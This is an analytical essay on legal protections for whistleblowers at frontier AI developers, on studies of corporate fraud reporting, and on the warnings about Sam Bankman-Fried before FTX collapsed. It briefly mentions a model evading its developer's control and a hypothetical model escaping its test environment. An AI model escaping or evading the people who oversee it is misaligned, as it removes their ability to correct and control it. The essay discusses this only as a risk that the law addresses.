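California's *SB 53* applies to frontier developers, defined as those that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It imposes stricter duties on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. In January 2026, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI, identified only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers. Others have presumably passed the threshold since.

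The law's largest benefit may be for ordinary employees. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. It must not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework. Breaking any of these rules is illegal, so California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports it. An engineer whose company skips a safety test promised in its framework can now report that as a violation.

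SB 53 protects an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law only if she is a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI notes that a broad reading would include everyone who works on information security, while a narrow one might include only part of the safety team. Until a court decides, an engineer who builds products and notices a dangerous flaw can't be sure that she qualifies. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a law firm's summary, refers only to "employees", which could make such an engineer too confident that she is protected.

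The danger must also be very large. The covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

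- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

LawAI objects that a risk of 49 deaths would not meet the threshold, though few disasters that killed 49 people would fall short, because serious injuries also count. Still, it is strange to ask employees to estimate the toll, since they can't know whether a flaw in a monitoring system would hurt ten people or ten thousand. Casualties from separate incidents aren't added together, so a model that threatened hundreds of people one at a time might not qualify.

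Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical company, whose model could easily be prompted to carry out cyberattacks, would probably fall outside this part of the law. Unless the harm to infrastructure was much worse, the attacks might cause tens of millions of dollars in damage, a small fraction of the threshold. LawAI also reads the law as excluding attacks that a human orders, as these would be. An employee would be more likely to be protected if she reported that the company had misdescribed its test results, provided that the false statement concerned catastrophic risk or the company's compliance with its framework.

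SB 53 protects covered employees who report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with power to investigate or fix the problem, but this list does not include third-party evaluators. If Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak told evaluators about a danger, as their account of their dismissal from OpenAI might suggest, the law would not have protected that message, but it might have protected the same message to the attorney general.

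Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous reporting channel. Each month they must update anyone who has made a report, and each quarter they must share reports with their officers and directors, excluding any whom a report accuses. LawAI notes that an employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but she is protected from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. If her belief is sincere but poorly founded, and managers work out who she is, she may have no claim under this part of the law. SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid them to try to identify her.

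LawAI says that reports to the attorney general carry no guarantee of confidentiality. This seems too strong, at least for the attorney general's telephone hotline. According to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis, officials must keep a caller's identity confidential during the initial review of a call.

SB 53 applies the two-step burden of proof described above to retaliation claims. A court can also order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend the order. For an employee with unvested shares, this could be worth more than damages, since keeping her job might let the shares continue to vest. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is no more than 0.002 per cent of any large developer's revenue. A large developer that breaks the law's other rules can be fined up to $1 million.

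Even when the law fully protects a whistleblower, their report may achieve little. LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that the emergency services office, which receives incident reports, has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour.

### Did late amendments hollow out SB 53?

SB 53 began as a much narrower bill. The California Legislature's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025) combined whistleblower protection with a plan for a public computing cluster. Lawmakers later added the safety frameworks and incident reports, and weakened the whistleblower protection. An intermediate version protected employees and contractors, according to a legislative analysis. The final law leaves out contractors and lets only covered employees report catastrophic risks.

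Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits the law for protecting internal reports and making companies tell staff about their rights, but concludes that it falls short. The law's exclusion of contractors is the best evidence for the stronger charge that amendments left it with little substance. Developers use contractors to attack their models and look for weaknesses, which is the work that reveals dangers. LawAI thinks that someone who works full time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that she is an employee, but she would have to risk reporting before she knew whether the law protected her.

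The amendments left contractors worse off but many employees better off. The final law halves the threshold of more than 100 deaths described in a California Assembly committee analysis. The duty to follow a published framework also gives ordinary employees something to report that the March version did not.

### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

A bill in Congress would cover many of the people SB 53 leaves out. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S.1792, 2025) would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law, a security lapse that might let someone steal an advanced AI system, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths for such a danger, and it covers AI in general, not just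 the largest models.

Federal courts have interpreted the phrase "substantial and specific danger" in cases brought by government employees. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), an appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. The case concerned a police chief who had warned that too few officers were patrolling a parkway, so a danger does not have to be catastrophic. The chief could point to a rise in accidents, but an AI researcher who warns of something that has never happened would find it harder to show that harm was likely.

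The dispute over the bill concerns the words "failure to appropriately respond". Gitau and colleagues, who work for groups that support the bill, want Congress to delete them. They argue that a whistleblower would have to show both a danger and an inadequate response by the company, and that no comparable statute requires this. A company could point to any response, however superficial, as a defence.

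This slightly overstates the burden, because the bill protects anyone who reasonably believes that the conduct she reports is a violation. She would need good reasons for thinking the response inadequate, but wouldn't have to prove that it was. The wording causes a more practical problem when a danger has only just been reported. If an engineer finds a flaw on Monday, tells her manager on Tuesday and is dismissed on Wednesday, the company has not yet had time to respond to the danger, and could argue that there was no failure for her to report.

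Supporters of the wording could reply that frontier developers create and study dangerous abilities all the time, and that a company that finds a danger and handles it well has done nothing wrong. That would be a reason to give the company a defence in an investigation of its safety practices, but not a good reason to let it punish the person who pointed out the danger.

A whistleblower who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could go to federal court if the department did not decide within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation, including her legal costs. Companies could not use an employment contract to make her give up these rights or take the dispute to private arbitration.

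It is less clear whether lost pay includes shares. Ganz and Koch's figures imply that a typical Anthropic engineer is paid $240,000 to $312,000 a year in cash. If she were out of work for a year, twice her lost pay would be $480,000 to $624,000 counting only cash, but more than $1.1 million counting shares as well. Gitau and colleagues say that courts disagree about unvested equity, and want the bill to mention it. They also want the bill to protect visa holders, let courts intervene before a case ends, and ban confidentiality agreements that discourage reports, as the SEC's Rule 21F-17 already does for securities violations.

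Outside evaluators are the largest group the bill leaves out. It defines an employer as someone who pays a person for work. METR pays its own staff and takes no money from developers. If a METR employee reported a danger at Anthropic, the bill would stop METR from punishing her, but it wouldn't stop Anthropic from barring her from the building or ending METR's access. Accenture's staff would have much the same problem, because Anthropic pays Accenture and Accenture pays them. A contractor whom a developer hires through an agency might have it too.

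Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone whom a developer has given access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. They point out that federal law already protects government contractors' employees who report wrongdoing, even though the government does not employ them. That seems the right model, since both groups need protection because of what they have seen, regardless of who pays them.

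The bill also omits violations of state law. An employee who told a federal agency that her company had broken SB 53 might have to show that the same conduct broke a federal law or created a specific danger.

### What has happened to the bill?

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S.1792) on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats, and the House has a companion bill, H.R. 3460. The Senate version went to the health, education, labor and pensions committee. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups wrote to the health committee's chairman in support of the bill.

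In June 2026 Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons tried a quicker route by proposing nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley also tried in late September to pass S.1792 by unanimous consent, a procedure that any senator can block, and that the bill was still pending on 5 November.

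Members of Congress were still negotiating over the defence bill on 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Its account of the talks is mostly about chip exports to China, and the whistleblower amendment's survival is uncertain. If neither the amendment nor the separate bill, S.1792, becomes law before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, S.1792 will lapse and would have to be reintroduced and start from the beginning. Democrats will then control both chambers, so Grassley, a Republican, will no longer chair the Judiciary Committee. But the bill has support from both parties, so it has a reasonable chance of returning.

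Other federal proposals could weaken state protection. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which contained some whistleblower protections but also blocked state laws on AI development for three years. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the two representatives then split the draft into 11 bills and put the safety rules for the largest models in the FRONTIER Act. According to Trahan's office, federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

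This could harm whistleblowers even if Congress left California's employment law alone. Employees can report breaches of SB 53 only because it imposes duties on companies. If federal law cancelled those duties, employees would keep their right to report violations but have fewer to report, unless federal rules created equivalent duties and employees could report breaches of those. Trahan has since been reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws, according to Lau and colleagues. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November.

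### Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank

Staff at listed companies such as Google and Meta have some federal protection. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* explains that Sarbanes-Oxley may protect them if they report securities fraud, fraud on shareholders or a violation of the SEC's rules. OpenAI's and Anthropic's staff should gain the same protection once their companies list their shares. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that an employee only has to show that her report contributed to her employer's decision against her, not that the employer meant to retaliate.

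The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 lets an employee who is punished for whistleblowing sue directly in federal court for twice the lost pay. It can apply to both private and listed companies. But in *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018) the Supreme Court ruled that it protects only people who have reported to the SEC, so an engineer who tells only her manager has no claim under it. The SEC also pays rewards for some reports, while neither SB 53 nor S.1792 provides for rewards.

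Both laws are meant to protect investors, so a safety report qualifies only if it also concerns what investors were told. Suppose a listed developer tells shareholders that its test agents cannot reach the internet, but its engineers know the agents can. An engineer who reports this may be protected, because the company may have misled its investors. If the company had said nothing about its test environment, the engineer would probably have no claim, though the danger to the public would be the same. A company could therefore reduce its exposure to such claims by telling investors less about safety, although it might then break disclosure rules if the risk was large enough to affect its share price.

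Contractors' employees may also benefit. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court ruled that Sarbanes-Oxley protects people who work for a listed company's private contractors. But the case concerned retaliation by the contractor itself, so the ruling gives an evaluator no obvious remedy if the developer cuts off her access.

### New York's labour law

New York protects more people than California and allows them to report smaller dangers. Its labour law covers current and former employees and individual contractors. They may report anything the employer does that they reasonably believe breaks a law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. LawAI notes that significant harm to even one person can be enough.

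The employee must normally make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before going to a public body. She can skip this step if, for example, she reasonably fears that managers will destroy evidence or that someone faces imminent and serious danger. A court can restore her job and award lost pay, plus punitive damages if the employer acted maliciously.

In 2026 New York's attorney general appealed to AI workers to come forward. The appeal may reach people who don't know they have these rights, but their protection still comes from the state's labour law. That law protects staff in AI companies' New York offices, but probably not a colleague in San Francisco who reports the same danger. The state's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027 and will give employees in New York more violations to report.

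### The EU Whistleblower Directive

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It covers employees, contractors, shareholders, volunteers, job applicants and people who work for a company's suppliers. It also protects colleagues and relatives who could suffer because of a report. LawAI notes that SB 53, by contrast, does not protect family members, and that in the San Francisco area both members of a couple often work in AI.

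The directive's burden of proof favours whistleblowers more than the American test does. Once someone shows that she made a protected report and then suffered harm, the court presumes the harm was retaliation, and the employer must justify its actions. The directive also protects a whistleblower who goes public if the authorities fail to act in time, or if she has reasonable grounds to think the public faces imminent danger. Gitau and colleagues want similar protection in S.1792 and call it unprecedented in the United States, though federal employees already have something like it. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled in favour of an air marshal who had told a reporter about cuts to flight security.

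But the directive applies to breaches of EU law, so it has a version of the problem that S.1792 tries to solve. The AI Act helps by requiring developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so an inadequate safeguard may be a breach. However, the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face break-in mainly to a research model used only internally, so a European employee who had warned about that model might have found that no duty applied to it.

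Location is the other obstacle, because the directive works through the national laws of EU countries. An engineer in Paris can use those laws against her employer there, but an engineer in San Francisco with an American contract would struggle to.

### One flaw, three whistleblowers

Suppose that three people discover that a developer's most capable model could escape from its test environment, though nothing has gone wrong yet. They are a safety engineer at the developer, a self-employed contractor whom the developer pays directly, and an outside evaluator at a nonprofit that takes no money from the developer. Each tells a suitable government authority, and the developer retaliates against all three. The table assumes that each works in the place whose law it describes.

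| Law | Engineer | Contractor | Outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general law | Only if she reasonably believes the flaw breaks a law, such as SB 53 | No, unless a court treats him as an employee | No |
| SB 53's protection for reporting dangers | Yes, if the danger meets the catastrophic-risk threshold | No, unless a court treats him as an employee | No |
| New York's labour law | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | Yes, on the same terms | No |
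| Sarbanes-Oxley | Only at a listed company, and only if she reasonably suspects fraud on investors or a breach of SEC rules | Unclear | Unlikely |
| Dodd-Frank | Only if she tells the SEC about a possible securities violation | Unclear | Unlikely |
| S.1792 (not yet law) | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific and she reasonably thinks the company has failed to respond appropriately | Yes, on the same terms | No |
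| EU directive | Yes, if she has reasonable grounds to think the flaw breaches the AI Act | Yes, on the same terms | Probably, on the same terms |

No court appears to have decided a case like this, so these answers are only interpretations of the laws. The engineer is best protected, but even she has to present the same flaw differently under each law. In California, she would be wise to check whether the company's published framework promises secure testing. If it does, she can report a breach of the framework without having to estimate how many people an escaped model might kill. Under S.1792, she could avoid the argument about the company's response if the flaw might also let an outsider steal the model, because the bill treats such a vulnerability as a security lapse in its own right.

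The evaluator has no clear protection against the developer under any of the American laws. Her best protection may be her employer's contract with the developer. Under METR's agreement with Anthropic, for example, METR could publish an embedded employee's warning about a risk even if Anthropic objected. But Anthropic can end that agreement, and evaluators with weaker contracts don't have this protection.

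### Employers' objections

Developers' most common objection is that whistleblowers could expose trade secrets. SB 53 limits this risk by protecting only reports made to a short list of recipients. It also exempts those reports from California's public records law, and the attorney general must strongly consider trade secrets and security before passing them to other officials. S.1792 has fewer safeguards. An employee could take her report to any member of Congress, and the bill has no rules for how the member's office should store it.

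Federal law gives people immunity for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An engineer who reveals a secret to explain a danger that is still legal might not have that immunity. S.1792 might not protect the engineer either, because it covers only "lawful" acts. Companies could use this gap to threaten people the bill is meant to help. Congress could close it by extending the immunity to reports of such dangers, as long as the recipient has to keep the information confidential.

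Security is a better objection to protecting whistleblowers than commercial secrecy. A detailed report of how a model can escape would also help someone who wanted to steal the model or help it escape, and government offices get hacked. That risk is a good reason to give agencies a secure way to receive reports and to tell employees to leave out technical details that nobody needs at first. Refusing to protect any whistleblowers is harder to justify on these grounds, because a worried employee without a safe official channel may go to a journalist instead.

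Employers also fear unfounded claims. An employee who expects a bad review could report a vague safety concern and then call her dismissal retaliation. Each law requires reasonable grounds for a report, so none protects a claim she knows to be false. The EU directive also requires penalties for people who knowingly make false reports. But the laws can protect a sincere mistake, and defending against even a weak claim takes time and money. A company that keeps honest performance records should usually be able to show that it would have dismissed a poor performer anyway.

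The objection is stronger against some of the additions that Gitau and colleagues propose. These would create a presumption that any punishment within 90 days of a report was retaliation, and would allow fines of up to 1 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue for each violation. A company with revenue of $50 billion could face a fine of $500 million over one dismissal. Its managers might be afraid to discipline anyone who had recently made a report, even people who deserved it. The presumption seems reasonable, since the company can rebut it with evidence that only it has. A fine that large would be easier to justify for repeated or deliberate retaliation than for a single disputed dismissal.

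## How often does whistleblowing expose fraud, and why did it fail at FTX?

Whistleblower laws only help if people come forward. How often they do is easiest to measure in corporate fraud, where investigators can usually establish what happened. Employees exposed about one in six frauds in a well-known study of large American companies, and employee tips uncovered nearly one in four in a recent worldwide survey.

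### Who exposes fraud at large companies?

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed in the United States between 1996 and 2004. They dropped foreign companies, companies with less than $750 million in assets, dismissed suits, and suits that settled for less than $3 million, which are often frivolous. This left 216 cases, including Enron and WorldCom. They read about 800 news articles on each case to work out who had first revealed the problem.

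Someone other than the company's own management or board exposed the fraud in 152 of the cases. Employees exposed 17 per cent of these, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed about 15 per cent, and journalists and industry regulators exposed 13 per cent each. Auditors exposed just over 10 per cent and the SEC 7 per cent, although checking company accounts is part of their job.

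The figure for employees may be too low. Dyck and colleagues credited whoever started the chain of events, so they attribute the exposure of Enron to The Wall Street Journal, not to Sherron Watkins, the executive who became famous as its whistleblower. They acknowledge that employees may have secretly tipped off some of the people they credited. Also, not every case was necessarily fraud, because the companies almost always settled without admitting anything, and some may have been careless rather than dishonest.

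The results for auditors are discouraging for anyone who hopes that paid evaluators will expose dangerous AI companies. Half of the auditors who revealed a client's fraud lost that client within the year or soon afterwards, compared with about 15 per cent of auditors whose client's fraud came out in another way. The auditors who revealed fraud did not win significantly more new clients to make up for the loss. The percentages imply that only about 16 auditors revealed fraud, so the exact figures are uncertain. An AI evaluator that exposed a company could likewise lose its access or its fee.

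### Why do fraud examiners report a higher figure?

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) surveys its examiners every two years about cases they have investigated. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips uncovered 43 per cent of them, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method.

Some of those tips came from customers and suppliers rather than whistleblowers. Employees sent 55 per cent of the tips, so employees' tips uncovered about 24 per cent of all the cases. Another 14 per cent were anonymous, and some of these presumably came from employees.

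Even the 24 per cent isn't comparable with Dyck and colleagues' 17 per cent. About 90 per cent of the ACFE cases involved people stealing or misusing their employer's assets, and the median loss was $104,000. Only 6 per cent involved false financial statements. A clerk who notices a colleague paying fake invoices can tell her manager, who will probably want to stop the theft. The large American cases mostly concerned what companies had told investors, and a manager who heard about the problem might have been responsible for it. Dyck and colleagues also asked who exposed a fraud after the company's own controls had failed, whereas ACFE includes frauds that a company found and dealt with quietly.

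An engineer who thinks her company is about to release a dangerous model is more like the Enron employee than the clerk, because she is objecting to a decision her managers made.

Both sources include only frauds that were discovered, so they show who exposed those cases but not how often an employee who knows about a fraud reports it. ACFE's cases are also not a random sample, because they come from examiners who chose to take part.

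### Why more reports can be a good sign

Most employees who report a problem do so inside the company. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports about accounting, harassment, safety, theft and other matters at more than 1,000 listed American companies. The companies with the most reports had fewer major lawsuits and government fines, and the amounts involved were lower.

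*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), by the same two researchers, gives figures from an earlier version of their study. When a company's use of its internal whistleblowing system was higher by one standard deviation (a measure of how much companies typically differ), it had 6.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4 per cent less in settlements. It was not reported to regulators more often.

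Their explanation is that every company has problems, and the number of reports partly measures how willing staff are to mention them. Suppose staff at one company report 10 per cent of its 100 problems, while staff at another report 60 per cent of its 50. The second company gets 30 reports and the first gets 10, though the first has twice as many problems. The second company's managers can also fix 30 problems before anyone sues.

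This is plausible, but the study can't show that the reports caused the improvement. Companies with weaker governance and companies whose accounts showed more signs of manipulation used their systems less. Well-run companies may therefore have both better reporting systems and fewer lawsuits. A company that hears about a problem early can also hide it more effectively, which would reduce lawsuits without helping anyone else. The data came from a firm that provides reporting systems and benefits from good news about them. The data are also proprietary, so other researchers can't easily check the result.

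ACFE's figures show a similar pattern. Organisations with a formal reporting channel had a median loss of $100,000 and detected the fraud after 11 months, compared with $150,000 and 17 months for those without one. The same doubt about cause and effect applies. But if an AI company began publishing how many safety reports it receives, treating a rise as bad news would be a mistake.

### How common is retaliation?

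Employees who expose large frauds have good reason to fear for their careers. In Dyck and colleagues' sample, 82 per cent of those whose names became public (probably 14 out of 17 people, judging by the percentages) said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. Many others never gave their names (either 37 or 45 per cent of the employees, as the paper contains both figures). A lawyer for James Bingham, who exposed accounting problems at Xerox, said that "he'll never get a job in Corporate America again".

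These are the employees' own accounts, and some are hard to interpret. Of the cases with a named employee, 29 per cent also involved a lawsuit over wrongful dismissal. Dyck and colleagues could not tell whether the company had fired these people for raising the problem internally or whether they had exposed it in revenge for being fired. But people who expected the worst retaliation may have kept quiet, in which case the sample understates the risk.

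Surveys of ordinary employees avoid some of these problems, but their results vary widely. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American research group, found that 44 per cent of US employees who had reported misconduct in 2017 said they had suffered retaliation. In 2020 the figure was 79 per cent. Workplaces probably didn't change that much in three years, so I don't put much weight on either number.

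### Do rewards work?

Financial rewards seem to make employees much more likely to expose fraud. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care but only 14 per cent in other industries. The government pays for much of American health care, and under the federal False Claims Act, someone who reports a fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30 per cent of the money it recovers. Three whistleblowers in the sample received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million.

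The difference remained after the researchers accounted for each industry's regulation and number of management layers. The sample probably included only about 20 health care cases, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger. Research by Heemin Lee, described in Chicago Booth's *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?*, suggests that state laws with similar rewards can also deter fraud.

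Legal protection alone had a less visible effect. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that employees exposed more fraud after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act introduced new protections in 2002, but their data end in 2004, which is early to judge a new law.

Critics worry that rewards encourage false claims. Dyck and colleagues found that shareholder suits were less often frivolous in health care than in other industries, counting a suit as frivolous if a judge dismissed it or it settled for less than $3 million. This evidence is reassuring but indirect, because it measures the quality of shareholders' lawsuits, not employees' reports.

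Most tips to the SEC's whistleblower reward programme lead to no payment. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. Its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) records about 27,000 tips and awards of more than $60 million to 48 people. Two people sent about 12,000 of those tips, after sending more than 14,000 the year before.

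In fiscal 2026, which ended in September, the SEC received about 26,000 tips and awarded more than $158 million to 65 people, according to National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* (2026). In fiscal 2023, it received only 18,000 tips but awarded about $600 million. Cases take years and a few very large awards can dominate a year's total, so the drop in awards doesn't mean that the tips have become worse.

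The number of false reports is unknown. The SEC denied awards to 275 people in fiscal 2025, but it can refuse to pay for an accurate tip if its staff did not use the information or had already asked the person about the matter. It barred only five people for repeatedly making frivolous claims for awards. The more serious problem may be that staff overlook a good tip among thousands of poor ones. Casey and Niblett's *Noise Reduction* uses a mathematical model to explore whether a system like the False Claims Act's, which lets whistleblowers take their own cases to court, can filter out poor information better than an agency can. A lawsuit presumably deters people with weak claims because it costs more than filling in a form. Whistleblower lawyers quoted in Jarvis's *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* (2026) say that AI is already causing a surge in tips, so the problem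 may get worse.

### What happened at FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2019. Customers deposited money and cryptocurrency there to trade. FTX secretly let Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also controlled, use those deposits to pay its debts and make investments. In November 2022 customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX couldn't pay them because more than $8 billion was missing. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

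Sam Bankman-Fried had been one of the largest funders of AI safety. FTX and Alameda invested about $500 million in Anthropic. FTX's charitable Future Fund gave more than $160 million to effective altruist causes, including research on AI risk, in under nine months of 2022. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, had persuaded Bankman-Fried, then a student, to earn a lot of money and give it away.

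### Who knew what?

TIME's 2023 article *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* gives the fullest account of the early warnings. Bankman-Fried started Alameda in 2017 with Tara Mac Aulay, who had run the Centre for Effective Altruism. Most of the early staff were effective altruists, and Jaan Tallinn reportedly lent the firm $110 million in cryptocurrency.

In April 2018 Mac Aulay and other managers asked Bankman-Fried to resign. In a document prepared for the meeting, they accused him of gross negligence, misreporting numbers and failing to tell investors about poor results, and wrote that he "will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain". He refused, so the managers and about half of the 30 staff left instead. Mac Aulay, an Australian, soon had to leave the United States because her visa depended on Alameda.

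According to TIME, at least three people warned MacAskill about Bankman-Fried in 2018 and 2019. Mac Aulay and others also warned Nick Beckstead, who later ran the Future Fund, and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. Mac Aulay complained that Bankman-Fried was dishonest, had taken full ownership of Alameda after promising to share it, and had inappropriate relationships with subordinates.

People disagree about how the leaders responded. Naia Bouscal, a former Alameda engineer, told TIME that MacAskill had taken Bankman-Fried's side and "basically threatened" Mac Aulay. But Bouscal is a close friend of Mac Aulay's and was relying on what Mac Aulay told her just after a phone call with MacAskill. In an email that TIME saw, someone else wrote that MacAskill had dismissed the concerns as "rumor". Many of the other sources were anonymous. MacAskill, Beckstead and Karnofsky did not give TIME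 their versions, and MacAskill and Beckstead said this was because an investigation was under way.

None of the people who gave these warnings claims to have reported a specific crime. A former Alameda employee points out in *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article* that they could not have known how FTX would treat its customers, because FTX did not exist yet. Even inside the companies, very few people seem to have known about the fraud. Halperin (2023), a lawyer who worked on the later investigation, notes that three of Bankman-Fried's colleagues, who had pleaded guilty, testified that only they and he knew.

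The warnings were about Alameda's handling of money as well as an unpleasant personality. Bouscal says Alameda did not know how much money it had and kept its own capital and its trading capital in one pool. FTX later collapsed because it had not kept customers' money separate from Alameda's.

Some invented numbers can illustrate how much complaints like these should have alarmed the leaders. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 founders commit a serious fraud, and that 80 per cent of the fraudsters attract such complaints, as do 20 per cent of the honest founders, since start-ups have many bitter disputes. Then 16 fraudsters and 196 honest founders would attract complaints, and a founder who attracted them would have about a 7.5 per cent chance of being a fraudster. That is nearly four times the original risk of 2 per cent. It would not justify a public accusation, but it would be a good reason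 to ask for audited accounts before relying on the founder's money.

The leaders' later support for Bankman-Fried is therefore harder to defend than their failure to predict the fraud. MacAskill replied "Very much so!" when Elon Musk asked in 2022 whether he would vouch for Bankman-Fried, and Beckstead went to work for Bankman-Fried.

*We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership has handled SBF*, a critical post from 2024, asks whether a group of leaders on Slack ignored a warning, four months before FTX collapsed, that Bankman-Fried was under criminal investigation. Such a warning would have been more serious than anything they heard in 2018, because it concerned a possible crime while FTX held customers' money.

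### Why the warnings did not travel

The people who complained in 2018 mostly did so in private conversations and emails. The document the managers had prepared stayed secret until TIME described it five years later. In 2019 the Centre for Effective Altruism internally investigated its links with Alameda, and one person it contacted said that MacAskill had helped to conduct the investigation. The results never became public. Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* appeared only after FTX collapsed. There were decent reasons for discretion, since the accusations were unproven and some concerned other people's private lives. But discretion meant that investors, customers and most of the groups that later took Bankman-Fried's money could not weigh the complaints.

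Bankman-Fried's position as a donor also protected him. One early employee who kept quiet told TIME that Bankman-Fried's standing in the movement and friendship with MacAskill discouraged people who hoped to work for an effective altruist organisation from criticising him. Someone who did warn others recalled Bankman-Fried saying that MacAskill and Karnofsky would believe him over them. Another person, who had worked closely with MacAskill, thought nobody would have given Bankman-Fried a second chance if he had not been so rich.

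No one was responsible for checking Bankman-Fried, either. The Centre for Effective Altruism could remove him from its own board, which he left in 2019, but it had no authority over Alameda or FTX. The managers took their complaints to philosophers and grant-makers because these were the most respected people in the movement. Those people could refuse his money or stop praising him, but could not inspect his accounts. A regulator might not have done much in 2018 with a complaint about sloppy bookkeeping at a small private trading firm. Professional investors such as Sequoia Capital had a strong financial reason to examine FTX, and they missed the fraud too.

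Fear of harming the cause is harder to document. Nobody has produced a message in which a leader says the movement should ignore the warnings for the sake of the donations. But someone who believes that grants could help prevent human extinction will find them very hard to turn down, even if she gains nothing personally. Carla Zoe Cremer's account of colleagues who discouraged criticism because it might reduce funding suggests that people in this field sometimes reason this way.

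### The investigation, the money and the reforms

Effective Ventures, the parent organisation of the Centre for Effective Altruism, hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. In December 2023 it announced that Mintz had found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures knew about the fraud. It did not publish the report because it said this could expose what people had said in confidence and weaken its legal position.

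The finding is believable, especially after the testimony at the trial, but it settles only the easiest question and leaves open who received the warnings about Bankman-Fried's honesty and what they did about them. Effective Ventures also chose the investigators and decided what to release, which made the investigation look less independent. The chief executive of its American arm acknowledged in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* that the organisation had made mistakes that harmed the effective altruism community.

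The British and American arms of Effective Ventures agreed to pay $26.8 million to FTX's bankruptcy estate, as Protos' *Probe finds Effective Ventures charity acted ‘diligently’ after FTX collapse* reports. According to Longterm Wiki, this equalled everything they had received from FTX in 2022. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, opened an inquiry and concluded that the trustees had acted quickly to protect the charity's assets and deal with conflicts of interest. The inquiry mainly examined whether the charity had protected itself after the collapse, so it does not settle whether leaders should have listened in 2018.

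AI safety organisations lost money as well. The Future Fund's staff resigned within days of the collapse and warned that the fund would probably never pay many of the grants it had promised. The Alignment Research Center, where METR began, said it would return a grant of $1.25 million because the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. The bankruptcy estate sought records from the Center for AI Safety about $6.5 million it had received. Anthropic had sold shares to FTX, so it had no grant to return. The estate sold those shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion to help repay creditors.

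Effective Ventures decided to turn its main projects, including the Centre for Effective Altruism and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, into separate legal entities. This should make each board's responsibilities clearer, and a scandal at one project is less likely to endanger the others. But it doesn't give anyone the job of checking a major donor or receiving complaints about one.

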